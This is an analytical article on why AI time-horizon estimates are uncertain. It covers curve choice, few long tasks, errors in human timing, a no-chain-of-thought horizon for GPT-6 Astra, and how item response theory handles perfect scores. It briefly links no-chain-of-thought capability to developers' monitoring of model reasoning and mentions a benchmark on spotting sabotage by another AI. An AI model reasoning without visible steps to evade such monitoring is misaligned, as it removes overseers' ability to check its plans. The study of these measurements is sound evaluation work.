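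One remedy is to let the curve level off slightly below 100%, so that occasional failures on easy tasks no longer flatten its slope. Barry tried this by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. Barry based this factor on human reliability research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, but didn't consider the exact number carefully. This lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 only modestly, to about 11 hours.

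Fixing the limit at 99.5% is safe because so small an allowance can't account for many failures. Fitting the limit to the results instead can produce absurd horizons near the top of a suite, though it would allow for the possibility that some models lapse more often than others. With the slope kept at 0.6, the earlier example of a model that passes eight of the ten 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 79 hours if the limit is 100%, 137 hours if it is 90%, and 261 hours if it is 85%. If the limit is 80%, the horizon is infinite, because the model already passes 16-hour tasks at the highest rate the limit allows, and the results don't show where its success rate would begin to fall.

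The model may have failed the two tasks because they were too long for it, or because it fails a fifth of all tasks regardless of length. Its results on short tasks help to distinguish these explanations, but in a suite with few failures, the evidence is weak either way. Only tasks long enough to make the model fail most of the time can show which is right. Assuming a lower maximum success rate can also make the fitted slope steeper, which pulls the estimated horizon back down, so even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

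### Which curve fits best?

Barry compared METR's logistic curve with 11 alternatives. One gives all models the same slope. Some approach 100% more slowly, which makes failures on easy tasks less surprising, and others measure the fit by squared errors, which reduces the influence of those failures. Several have no fixed formula. A spline joins short pieces of curve, so its shape can follow the results, and a rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

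For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. For recent models, most of the alternatives gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than METR's curve did, and some gave 80% horizons up to twice as long. Estimates for older models changed less. The results generally stayed within the published intervals, and Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

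To find which curve predicts best, Barry used cross-validation, which tests a curve on results left out of the fit. For each model, Barry removed one family of related tasks, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the model's success on the missing family. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because tasks in the same family are so alike.

The shared slope did best on both of Barry's measures of error. Barry had first tried moving each model's slope partway towards the average, and the predictions improved the further the slopes moved. This suggests that most of the variation in slopes between models is noise. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of error. For Opus 4.6, Barry's figures imply a horizon of a little over eight hours with the shared slope, compared with 12 hours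 with its own slope.

There are good reasons to prefer the shorter estimate. A shared slope is fitted to dozens of models whose success rates fall to 50% well within the suite's range of task lengths, so one model's failures on easy tasks hardly affect it. But cross-validation measures average prediction error across all models, most of which were weaker than Opus 4.6. If the newest models have flatter curves, a shared slope will underestimate their horizons while barely raising the average error.

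Splines did less well in Barry's comparison. METR had earlier said it would like to use them but had too few tasks to estimate more than one or two extra parameters for each model. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this problem by fitting one spline for all models, which describes how difficulty rises with human time. This spline beat the straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, a range in which difficulty hardly rises with task length. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincided.

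That agreement is limited evidence, because cross-validation can only use existing tasks, and none of METR's tasks in TH1.1 takes more than 30 hours. A curve may predict held-out tasks of 10 or 20 hours well and still be badly wrong at 100. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue for longer tasks. If difficulty flattened out from 30 to 450 hours, as it does between two and 30 minutes, a model that could do half of all 30-hour tasks would soon manage 450-hour ones as well, and an extrapolation from today's suite would greatly underestimate its horizon. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the extrapolation would overestimate it.

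Some of the flexible methods don't extrapolate. One of Barry's alternatives fits a separate short line around each task length, using mainly tasks of similar length. When Barry added random errors to the human times to test their effect, this method sometimes gave no 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, because the fitted success rate never fell that low. That result is no use to anyone who needs a point on a chart, but it is accurate, because the tasks had not shown a length at which the model's success rate drops to 50%.

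The published intervals leave out this uncertainty about shape because the bootstrap refits the same logistic curve every time. They also leave out uncertainty in the human times, and including it widened the intervals by 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

The same problem appeared in September 2026 on a different suite. Most current models write intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read these steps to check what a model is planning. Researchers therefore want to know how much a model can do without writing them. The study *Think Fast* had measured this as a time horizon, using many collections of short problems with known or estimated human completion times. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied that method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

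The researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks and told it to give its final answer immediately. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 did on four. The standard fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5.

The researchers didn't trust the 2.5-hour estimate. The fitted curve was very flat, with a slope of 0.19 per doubling of human time, and the 80% horizon was one minute. Half of the bootstrap estimates were above 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problem in the suite. In 6.6% of the resampled suites, success varied so little between questions that no curve could be fitted. The results for single benchmarks were even stranger. Astra made almost no mistakes on 5,250 questions about cause and effect, and the fitted horizon was 215 hours.

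They tried two ways around the problem. First, they left out every saturated benchmark, which gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes. They warned that this is probably too short because it excludes the problems that Astra does best. The excluded benchmarks also contain much of the progress since GPT-5.5. Scores rose from 44% to 100% on the questions about cause and effect, and from 63% to 100% on a test of following a chain of references.

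The second was to invent ten benchmarks with human times between two and 96 hours and assume that Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to one hour. The invented failures do what real long tasks would do in an ordinary suite, which is to force the curve down on the right. But the answer depends on how many of them the researchers add. The table shows the median bootstrap estimate, which was 7.2 hours with none:

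| Shortest invented benchmark | 1 added | 3 added | 10 added | 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 39 minutes | 21 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 47 minutes | 28 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |

Making the invented benchmarks 16 times longer changes the median by a factor of less than two. Increasing their number from one to 20 changes it by a factor of about four, and there is no principled way to choose that number. The researchers used ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks.

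A reader of the post asked what evidence supported the zeros, since the fitted curve didn't predict them. The researchers answered that the curve was uninformative once so many benchmarks were saturated, and that Astra did badly even on some short puzzles. It solved 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, a related number grid, so it would presumably solve no sudoku that takes a person many hours.

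This is convincing for puzzles but much less so for other work. Astra's fitted horizon was 1.5 hours on a benchmark about spotting sabotage in another AI system's actions, and 32 seconds on KenKen, so it could do well or badly on a new two-hour benchmark depending on the subject. A score of zero on every task of two hours or more is therefore a strong assumption, and the upper limit of one hour depends largely on it. The lower limit of eight minutes is safer, because even the fit without the saturated benchmarks gave a slightly longer horizon.

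The researchers settled on a range of eight minutes to one hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. The whole range is above the seven minutes that *Think Fast* had predicted for 2028, so the conclusion that Astra was well ahead of the forecast doesn't depend on the invented benchmarks, but the estimated growth rate does. Starting from GPT-5.5's three minutes, the same Astra answers give 1.6 doublings of the horizon if the saturated benchmarks are left out, 2.6 with the invented ones and 5.6 on the original suite. A doubling time calculated from these two models would therefore vary by a factor of three and a half.

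## How much rests on a few long tasks and on guesses about human time?

The researchers who studied GPT-6 Astra had to invent failures on hypothetical problems longer than any they had. METR's suites include real long tasks, but not many, and METR has measured human completion times for only a handful of them. This matters most for the newest models, whose success rates fall to 50% only on the longest tasks.

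TH1 had 14 long tasks, meaning tasks with a human time of eight hours or more. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these counts:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Long tasks | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Long tasks with estimated human times | 8 | 26 |
| Upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 ÷ its horizon | 4.4 | 2.3 |

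With the extra tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed, and its upper end fell from about 21 hours to about 12. But the bootstrap treats every human time as exact, so the interval leaves out errors in estimating those times. These errors probably matter more in TH1.1, where 84% of the long tasks have estimated human times, compared with 57% in TH1.

The estimated human times are concentrated among the long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66. If 26 of those are long tasks, only about one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated time.

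### Why long tasks are hard to time

Timing people on long tasks takes many hours of professional work. If a task takes 12 hours and half of the attempts fail, METR needs about four attempts to get two successful times, which could take 48 hours. At that rate, the 26 long tasks without measured times would take about 1,250 hours, half as many as METR collected for the entire original study.

Thomas Kwa, one of that study's main authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that creating tasks and timing people were both "super expensive", and that the team did the least work that would give a robust enough result. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the study said they had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Those tasks were enough to estimate a trend over six years, but they left few for measuring the models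 that came next.

METR also needs people with the right expertise who will spend a day or more on one problem. Alexander Barry explains in a study for METR that some tasks have no measured time because METR asked nobody to attempt them, nobody chose to, or everyone who tried failed. People succeeded in 95% of the timed attempts at the shortest questions, but in only 51% of the timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR therefore has to guess the human time most often for the tasks that people find hardest, which are the ones that could show how capable the newest models are.

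### When a handful of tasks decides the horizon

The blogger shash42 complained about a different 14 tasks in TH1, those that take people one to four hours. The best models' horizons were in that range in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the six two- to four-hour tasks. Those failures lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes.

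Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because hacking skills are dangerous. If so, the model's horizon was short partly because of that caution, which has little to do with how long a project the model could handle.

A developer could also lengthen a model's horizon by training it on the subjects that HCAST covers. The public description of HCAST gives the topic of every task, so a company could collect training problems in cybersecurity and machine learning and gain several passes in the range of task lengths that matters. The blogger didn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose, but companies already train models on these subjects for commercial reasons, which would have the same effect on the horizon.

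Barry tested a narrower version of this concern by leaving out the 34 tasks in TH1.1 whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down, so there was no general sign that models had learned the public tasks. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in TH1.1 are all public and count as eight hours each. Opus 4.5 passed one of them in every run and the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. On those four, Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve making a program faster or improving a model, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work.

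The improvement therefore seems real, but a strength in one kind of work added almost five hours to a horizon that people read as a measure of general software work. A shortage of tasks can shift horizons in either direction. Cybersecurity contests shortened the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and RE-Bench lengthened that of Opus 4.6. Barry's check also doesn't rule out the blogger's concern, because a model trained on similar problems would do better on the private tasks too.

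### The replies to the critique

*How to game the METR plot* also argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The blogger reproduced the trend from each model's overall score alone, using the same slope for every model. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated each horizon mainly from tasks of about that length and got a similar trend with wider intervals.

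The trend is therefore not an artefact of the curve, but converting scores to hours makes small differences look large. As one reader noted, o3 scored about 66% on TH1, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%, and Opus 4.5's horizon was three times o3's. The nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 is roughly 15 of the 170 tasks, so each doubling of the horizon came from passing nine or ten more tasks.

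Some of those passes may depend on which tasks METR included. The blogger doubted that human time predicts success on tasks longer than a minute, and another reader checked this by leaving out the 66 shortest questions. The average success rate across models still fell by seven to eight percentage points with each doubling of human time, almost exactly as before. But human time explained only about half of the variation in success between tasks, compared with 83% when the short questions were included.

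One of the original authors correctly replied that a narrower range of task lengths naturally weakens the correlation. But tasks of the same length still differ greatly in difficulty, and with only six or eight of them, those differences can change the estimated horizon a lot.

Kwa agreed that the small number of tasks was one of the main limitations. In the post for METR, he explained that the original study was designed to estimate the long-run growth rate, and from it the date when models would reach a horizon of one working month, not the exact horizon of any one model. He stands by the long-run result that the horizon doubles every six to seven months, but warns that there is too little data for some analyses of subsets, and he worries more as the benchmark nears saturation.

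This is a good defence of the six-year trend, but it doesn't answer a commenter who objected that the industry has changed so much that people need to know the recent rate, which rests on far fewer tasks. METR did add tasks to the range that the blogger criticised, but four months later Claude Mythos Preview had created the same problem in the range above 16 hours.

### Why random errors lengthen the newest models' horizons

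Adding tasks would help less if their human times were wrong. Barry estimated the typical error by comparing how long different people took on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with times METR later measured. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's best-estimate time, and about 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. So if experts estimate that a task takes eight hours, there is about an 80% chance that the real human time is between two and 32 hours.

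Measured times are more reliable when several people succeed. If four people complete a task, the error in their geometric mean is half as large on a logarithmic scale as the error in one person's time, and 80% of such means should be within a factor of about 1.6. The figure for experts' estimates may be optimistic for long tasks, because Barry could check only tasks that somebody had completed. Only five of the tasks METR now counts as long have measured times.

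Random errors in estimates of human time make the longest recorded times in a suite more often too long than too short. A task recorded at 16 hours is more likely to be an eight-hour task that an expert overestimated than a 32-hour task that an expert underestimated, because the suite has many eight-hour tasks and few 32-hour ones. In the middle of the suite, where some tasks recorded at one hour really take 30 minutes and others take two hours, the errors largely cancel out.

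Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that really take eight hours, four that take 16 and none that take longer. Experts estimate the length of half the tasks in each group correctly, double it for a quarter and halve it for the other quarter. Seven tasks then have a recorded time of 16 hours, but five of them really take eight. A model with a real horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 would pass 35% of tasks that really take 16 hours, but it passes 46% of these seven. The fitted curve is too high at 16 hours, so it crosses 50% at too long a task length.

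To estimate the size of this bias, Barry used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The existing errors in the human times can't be removed, so Barry added further random errors of various sizes, made 200 altered copies of the data at each size, and recorded how much the horizons grew. Barry then extended the trend between error size and horizon length backwards to estimate what the horizons would be with no errors.

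The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry roughly estimates a 30% reduction for frontier models but can't rule out anything between zero and 60%. The range is this wide because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, which would take a 60% reduction to undo.

This correction overlaps with the choice of curve, because random errors in human times flatten a model's fitted curve. The shared slope had already shortened the horizon of Opus 4.6, and removing the errors reduced it by only 6% more. After the correction, the four methods it could be applied to gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Subtracting both 30% for errors in human times and the full difference between curves would therefore count part of the same effect twice.

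Barry also tried a simpler check, reducing every human time above eight hours to eight. There are good reasons to think several of the tasks take at least that long, so this should remove the worst overestimates without going too far. Recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some were still above eight hours. Barry took this as a sign that the long horizons didn't come from a few wildly overestimated tasks. But the check can't detect a two-hour task recorded as six hours, so the real correction could be larger.

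The errors had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, because those models' success rates fell to 50% at task lengths well within the suite's range. Correcting the errors would lower the end of the trend and leave the rest largely unchanged. A 30% reduction in a horizon is about half a doubling, or about ten weeks of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A 60% reduction would be almost six months of progress.

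### What the failed attempts could add

METR ignores failed human attempts, which introduces an error in the opposite direction. When a person gives up, the time they would have needed is censored, meaning it is known only to be above some limit.

Survival analysis is a standard statistical method for such data. If two people complete a task in four and six hours and a third gives up after eight, METR would use the geometric mean of the two successful times, 4.9 hours. Survival analysis estimates the human time that makes all three results most probable, including the result that the third person needed more than eight hours. With the spread between people that Barry found, the estimate is about seven hours, 43% longer.

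The true correction to models' horizons could be smaller or larger than the 28% to 47% that ErnestScribbler found. Survival analysis normally assumes that when people stop is unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. Someone who fails because they lack the right expertise would have needed longer than a suitable person, so counting their attempt makes the task look too long. But people who can see that a task will take days may quit after an hour, and a lower bound of one hour is then far below the task's real length.

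*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failures differently, to measure the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human professionals. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's horizon over the same period. METR gives little weight to the human success rates because the people had a poor incentive to finish long tasks. That objection is serious here because the measure counts a person who leaves a hard task for an easier one as unable to do the hard one, which makes it easier for a model to overtake people on long tasks than on short ones.

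For the newest models, the corrections for failed attempts and for random errors roughly cancel out. A 30% reduction followed by an increase of 28% to 47% would leave the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 or 12 hours. Only the increase applies to older models, so applying both corrections would make recent growth look slower. This calculation is rough, because Barry and ErnestScribbler worked separately and did not design their corrections to be combined.

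### Which errors change the growth rate?

If all human times are off by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's professionals. If they took half as long on every task, every model's horizon would also be halved. ErnestScribbler considered a shared error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals 1.2 doublings. At the recent rate, that would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about five months.

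Errors that grow with task length do change the rate. Suppose the recorded time is related to the true time, both in minutes, by

recorded time = c × (true time)^k

or, in logarithms,

log₂ recorded time = log₂ c + k × log₂ true time

The constant c is the same for all tasks, so it doesn't affect growth. But each true doubling appears as k doublings, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. If experts estimate one-minute tasks correctly but overestimate longer tasks by a gradually growing factor, which reaches two at 16 hours, k is 1.10 and METR would measure a doubling time 9% too short.

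This is a small error because the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths. Kwa also argues that because the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors related to task length would have little effect on the long-run rate. He acknowledges that this argument is less reassuring about the past year or two. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out to him that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

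The next table shows the difference, assuming that the human times for short tasks are correct and that an error in the times for long tasks changes only the horizon of Opus 4.6. Each doubling time is calculated from Opus 4.6 and one earlier model, either GPT-2 (released seven years earlier, with a horizon of two seconds) or o3 (released about ten months earlier, with a horizon of two hours).

| True human times of long tasks | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-2 | Doubling time since o3 |
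|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as recorded | 6 hours | 6.3 months | 6.3 months |
| As recorded | 12 hours | 5.8 months | 3.9 months |
| Twice as long as recorded | 24 hours | 5.5 months | 2.8 months |

A twofold error in the human times for long tasks would hardly change the seven-year growth rate, but it could account for all of the apparent speedup over the last ten months. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR recorded, the time horizon doubled no faster after o3 than it had on average since GPT-2.

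This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time hardly changed in a reanalysis that allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had completed, and tasks for which METR had only estimated the human time. This strongly supports the long-run trend, but allowing for uncertainty about each task is not the same as allowing for a consistent error across long tasks.

One such mistake could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times of long tasks would then be too short, as in the last row of the table. Leaving out failures could have a similar effect even if METR assigned people at random. Almost everyone succeeds on the shortest questions, so the times for those questions cover nearly the whole group. The times for harder tasks come only from the people who succeeded, who were probably faster than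 average. Including the failures, as ErnestScribbler did, partly corrects for this.

METR has also found similar growth on other benchmarks. A critic of METR replied in Transformer, a publication about AI, that many of those benchmarks also rely on annotators' guesses instead of measured times, and that AI companies train their models for all of them. Agreement between several trends is weak evidence if the same kind of mistake affects each one. METR's own test on SWE-bench Verified gives some support to the critic's point about guesses. Annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs take, and the fitted doubling time was half as long as on METR's tasks.

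## How does item response theory treat a perfect score?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, from the same table of passes and failures. It therefore doesn't need the human times that METR's method uses to measure the difficulty of each task. Many large testing programmes use IRT to score examinations, and some of their candidates get everything right. The usual estimation method gives those candidates an infinite ability, so the testers have to add an assumption before they can report a number.

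### Three models of passing an item

IRT puts test-takers and items on one scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of a pass depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. The pass rate is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above.

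The two-parameter model gives each item its own slope, or discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty passes 73% of the time if the slope is 1 and 88% if it is 2. METR's formula has the same form, but it replaces ability with the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as an application of IRT. However, METR gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the two-parameter model gives each item its own slope.

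The three-parameter model allows for guessing. *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (2022), a textbook, derives it by adding two ways to get an item right. The test-taker may solve it, with the probability P₂ from the two-parameter model, or may fail to solve it and guess correctly:

P = P₂ + guessing × (1 − P₂)

On a question with four equally tempting options, the guessing parameter is about 0.25, so a test-taker who knows nothing has about a 25% chance of answering correctly. The US national school assessment uses a model with this parameter for its multiple-choice questions, according to *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, part of the National Center for Education Statistics' technical documentation.

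All three models assume that a single number describes each test-taker. Livingston (2020) points out in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that a history test with questions on government, technology and the arts doesn't strictly meet this assumption but may come close enough. AI models can depart further from it, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results showed.

Item response models also need a lot of data. Livingston suggests at least 150 responses to each item for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, but Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 AI models.

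### How much information does an item carry?

In IRT, an item's information is a measure of how precisely its result locates a test-taker's ability. It equals the square of the rate at which P changes with ability, divided by P × (1 − P), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. In the two-parameter model that rate is slope × P × (1 − P), so the formula simplifies to:

information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

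An item with a slope of 1 provides information of 0.25 when the test-taker's pass rate is 50%. The information falls to 0.0475 at a pass rate of 95% and to 0.0099 at 99%. A tester would need 53 items with a 95% pass rate, or about 250 with a 99% pass rate, to learn as much about ability as from ten items with a 50% pass rate.

An item therefore gives the most information when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, as Esposito and Zhang assumed. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports the same pattern on AI benchmarks, where many items give very little information about the weakest and strongest models.

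A steep slope makes an item more informative near its difficulty but less informative far above it. For a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, an item with a slope of 2 provides about twice as much information as one with a slope of 1 (0.42 compared with 0.20). For a test-taker three units above, the steeper item provides less than a quarter as much (0.010 compared with 0.045). A benchmark made of steep items of similar difficulty will therefore measure models well while their ability is near that difficulty, then saturate abruptly as they improve.

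The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, which is the sum of the information from each item. The following table applies this to ten Rasch items of difficulty 0.

| True ability | Chance of passing one item | Chance of passing all ten | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 73% | 4% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 1.0 |
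| 3 | 95% | 62% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 3.9 |

### Why the estimate is infinite

Maximum likelihood, the usual method of estimating ability, chooses the value that makes the observed results most probable. *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020), a post by the developers of the test-analysis package dexter, shows that for Rasch items that all have difficulty 0, the estimate is the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures. Nine passes out of ten give ln(9/1) = 2.20, but with ten passes the number of failures is zero and the estimate is infinite.

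The third column of the table shows that the chance of passing all ten items keeps rising with ability, so for any finite value, a higher one fits the perfect score better. An ability of 5 makes the result only a little more probable than an ability of 4 does, but maximum likelihood favors the higher value however small the difference.

The two-parameter model estimates ability from which items a test-taker passed as well as how many. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* gives an example with two items, one with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the other with difficulty 2 and slope 2. Someone who passes only the first has an estimated ability of 1.05. Someone who passes only the second has the same score but an estimate of about 2.1. The extra detail doesn't help with a perfect score, because there is only one way to pass both items, and the estimate is again infinite.

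Briggs also fitted the model to 1,500 students' answers to 31 questions from a Colorado mathematics test. Two students had perfect scores, and the software returned "Inf" as their ability.

The same problem affects items. If every test-taker passes an item, its estimated difficulty is minus infinity, and if none does, the estimate is plus infinity. An item that no AI model has yet solved is harder than the others, but the results can't show how much harder.

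### Adding a prior distribution

One remedy is to state in advance how ability is likely to vary among test-takers. This is the prior distribution, and testers usually choose a normal curve with a mean of 0. They multiply it by the likelihood of the results to get the posterior distribution. The prior falls towards zero at high abilities faster than the likelihood rises, so the posterior has a peak even for a perfect score.

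Testers can report the peak of the posterior distribution (the posterior mode) or its average (the posterior mean). *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* explains that adaptive tests, which choose each item based on earlier answers, often start with the posterior mean because a candidate's first few answers may all be correct.

For ten passes on ten Rasch items of difficulty 0, the posterior mode is the ability at which

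10 × (1 − P) = ability / (standard deviation of the prior)²

The left side is the upward pull of the ten passes, which weakens as P approaches 1. The right side is the downward pull of the prior, which strengthens as ability rises above 0. The two sides are equal at an ability of about 1.63 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, and at about 2.65 when it is 2.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mode |
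|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 5.25 |

The test results are identical in every row, so the estimates differ only because of the prior. The estimate also depends on whether we use the posterior mode or mean. The posterior means for the first two rows are 1.71 and 2.98.

A school system may have good evidence for its prior. If it has tested thousands of pupils of the same age on a test of suitable difficulty, it knows roughly how much their abilities vary, and a pupil with a perfect score is probably one of the abler ones in that group. But developers build a new AI model to surpass earlier ones, so it isn't a random draw from the same group, and a prior based on earlier models will pull its estimated ability back towards theirs.

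Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, measured how much ability estimates depend on the group. Choi placed the same 200 simulated people in increasingly able populations and re-estimated the item difficulties each time. Raising the population's average ability by three standard deviations shifted the 200 people's estimates by 71% of the spread of scores, even though their true abilities hadn't changed. Ordinary IRT software defines 0 as the average of whatever group it analyses, so scores from different groups aren't comparable unless testers fix the item difficulties first.

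### Warm's weighted likelihood

Thomas Warm proposed a method in 1989 that requires no beliefs about the test-takers. Maximum likelihood tends to overestimate high abilities and underestimate low ones on short tests. To reduce this bias, Warm multiplied the likelihood by the square root of the test's information. Information falls towards zero when ability is far above the items, so the product has a peak even for a perfect score. Magis and Verhelst proved in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (2016) that the estimate is always finite, whatever the number of items and the pattern of answers. Their proof covers all three models above and a four-parameter version.

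For equally hard Rasch items, the method amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the results:

ability = difficulty + ln((passes + ½) / (failures + ½))

Ten passes out of ten then give ln(10.5/0.5) = ln 21, or about 3.04. According to dexter, this is also the posterior mode under the Jeffreys prior. Warm knew of this connection but objected to the Bayesian interpretation, because a Bayesian would need different priors for two groups known to differ in ability, even if they took the same test, whereas Warm's weight depends only on the test.

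Because of that independence, the estimate for a perfect score reflects the length of the test more than the ability of the person. A perfect score on 100 items of difficulty 0 gives an estimate of ln 201 = 5.30, compared with 3.04 for ten items. A test-taker with a true ability of 6 has a 98% chance of passing all ten items, and their estimates would average about 3.0, half the true value. Warm's correction removes the main part of the bias as tests get longer, but ten items far below someone's ability are too few for it to work.

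### Conventions and lower bounds

Many programmes use a simpler fix. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) describes eight, including deducting a fraction of a point from the perfect score, extrapolating from the next-highest scores, and adding an imaginary pass and an imaginary failure. Deducting half a point turns ten out of ten into 9.5, which gives an ability of 2.94. Winsteps, a widely used Rasch program, deducts 0.3 of a point by default (*EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*), which gives 3.48. Some programmes instead set a highest obtainable score, and *Establishing LOSS and HOSS for Scale Scores Using Yen's Procedure* (Fu, 2013) describes a method for doing this.

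Wright acknowledges that all eight fixes assume that whoever gave this person the test thought it suitable. A perfect score should therefore mean an ability only slightly above the test's range. Wright's rule of thumb is to place that ability 1.0 to 1.2 units above the estimate for a person who makes one mistake, and to require a convincing reason for anything higher. In the ten-item example, that would be between 3.2 and 3.4.

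The belief is reasonable when a teacher chooses a test for a class, but much less so for an AI benchmark, because developers often run old benchmarks on new models to compare their scores with earlier ones. A model released two years after the benchmark may be far above its range.

A lower bound avoids this assumption. A test-taker with an ability of 1.05 has a 5% chance of passing all ten items, and anyone less able has a smaller chance. We can therefore report with 95% confidence that the ability is at least 1.05. One of Wright's eight fixes uses the same calculation with a 50% chance, which gives a much less cautious bound of 2.63.

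The lower bound still depends on the model, in particular on the assumption that the items are independent. If the ten items are really five pairs, and anyone who passes one of a pair always passes the other, they provide only as much evidence as five items, and the bound falls from 1.05 to 0.20. Adding items raises the bound slowly. A perfect score on 100 independent items of difficulty 0 gives a bound of 3.49, and there is still no upper limit.

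The gaps between the methods look small on the ability scale but are large in hours. Suppose the ten items are the 16-hour tasks from the earlier example, and that a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human time. Each unit of ability is then 1/0.6 = 1.7 doublings of the time horizon. In place of an infinite horizon, the methods above give:

| Method | Ability | Time horizon |
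|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (95% confidence) | 1.05 | 54 hours |
| Posterior mode, prior standard deviation 1 | 1.63 | 106 hours |
| Posterior mode, prior standard deviation 2 | 2.65 | 341 hours |
| Half a point deducted | 2.94 | 480 hours |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 3.04 | 539 hours |
| 0.3 of a point deducted | 3.48 | 887 hours |

Excluding the lower bound, the estimates differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings, which is more than a year of progress at METR's recent rate. Wright calls most of the differences between the eight fixes "hair-splitting". That is fair if the aim is to give a few top pupils a sensible mark, but the differences matter when estimating a growth rate from data whose latest point is a perfect score.

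### Would a scale with a maximum help?

An ability scale with an upper limit might avoid the trouble caused by one without. Choi studied a model in which ability runs from 0 (a person can do none of the tasks in a subject) to 1 (they can do all of them). Choi expected any advantage over ordinary IRT to appear among strong performers on a test that was too easy for them.

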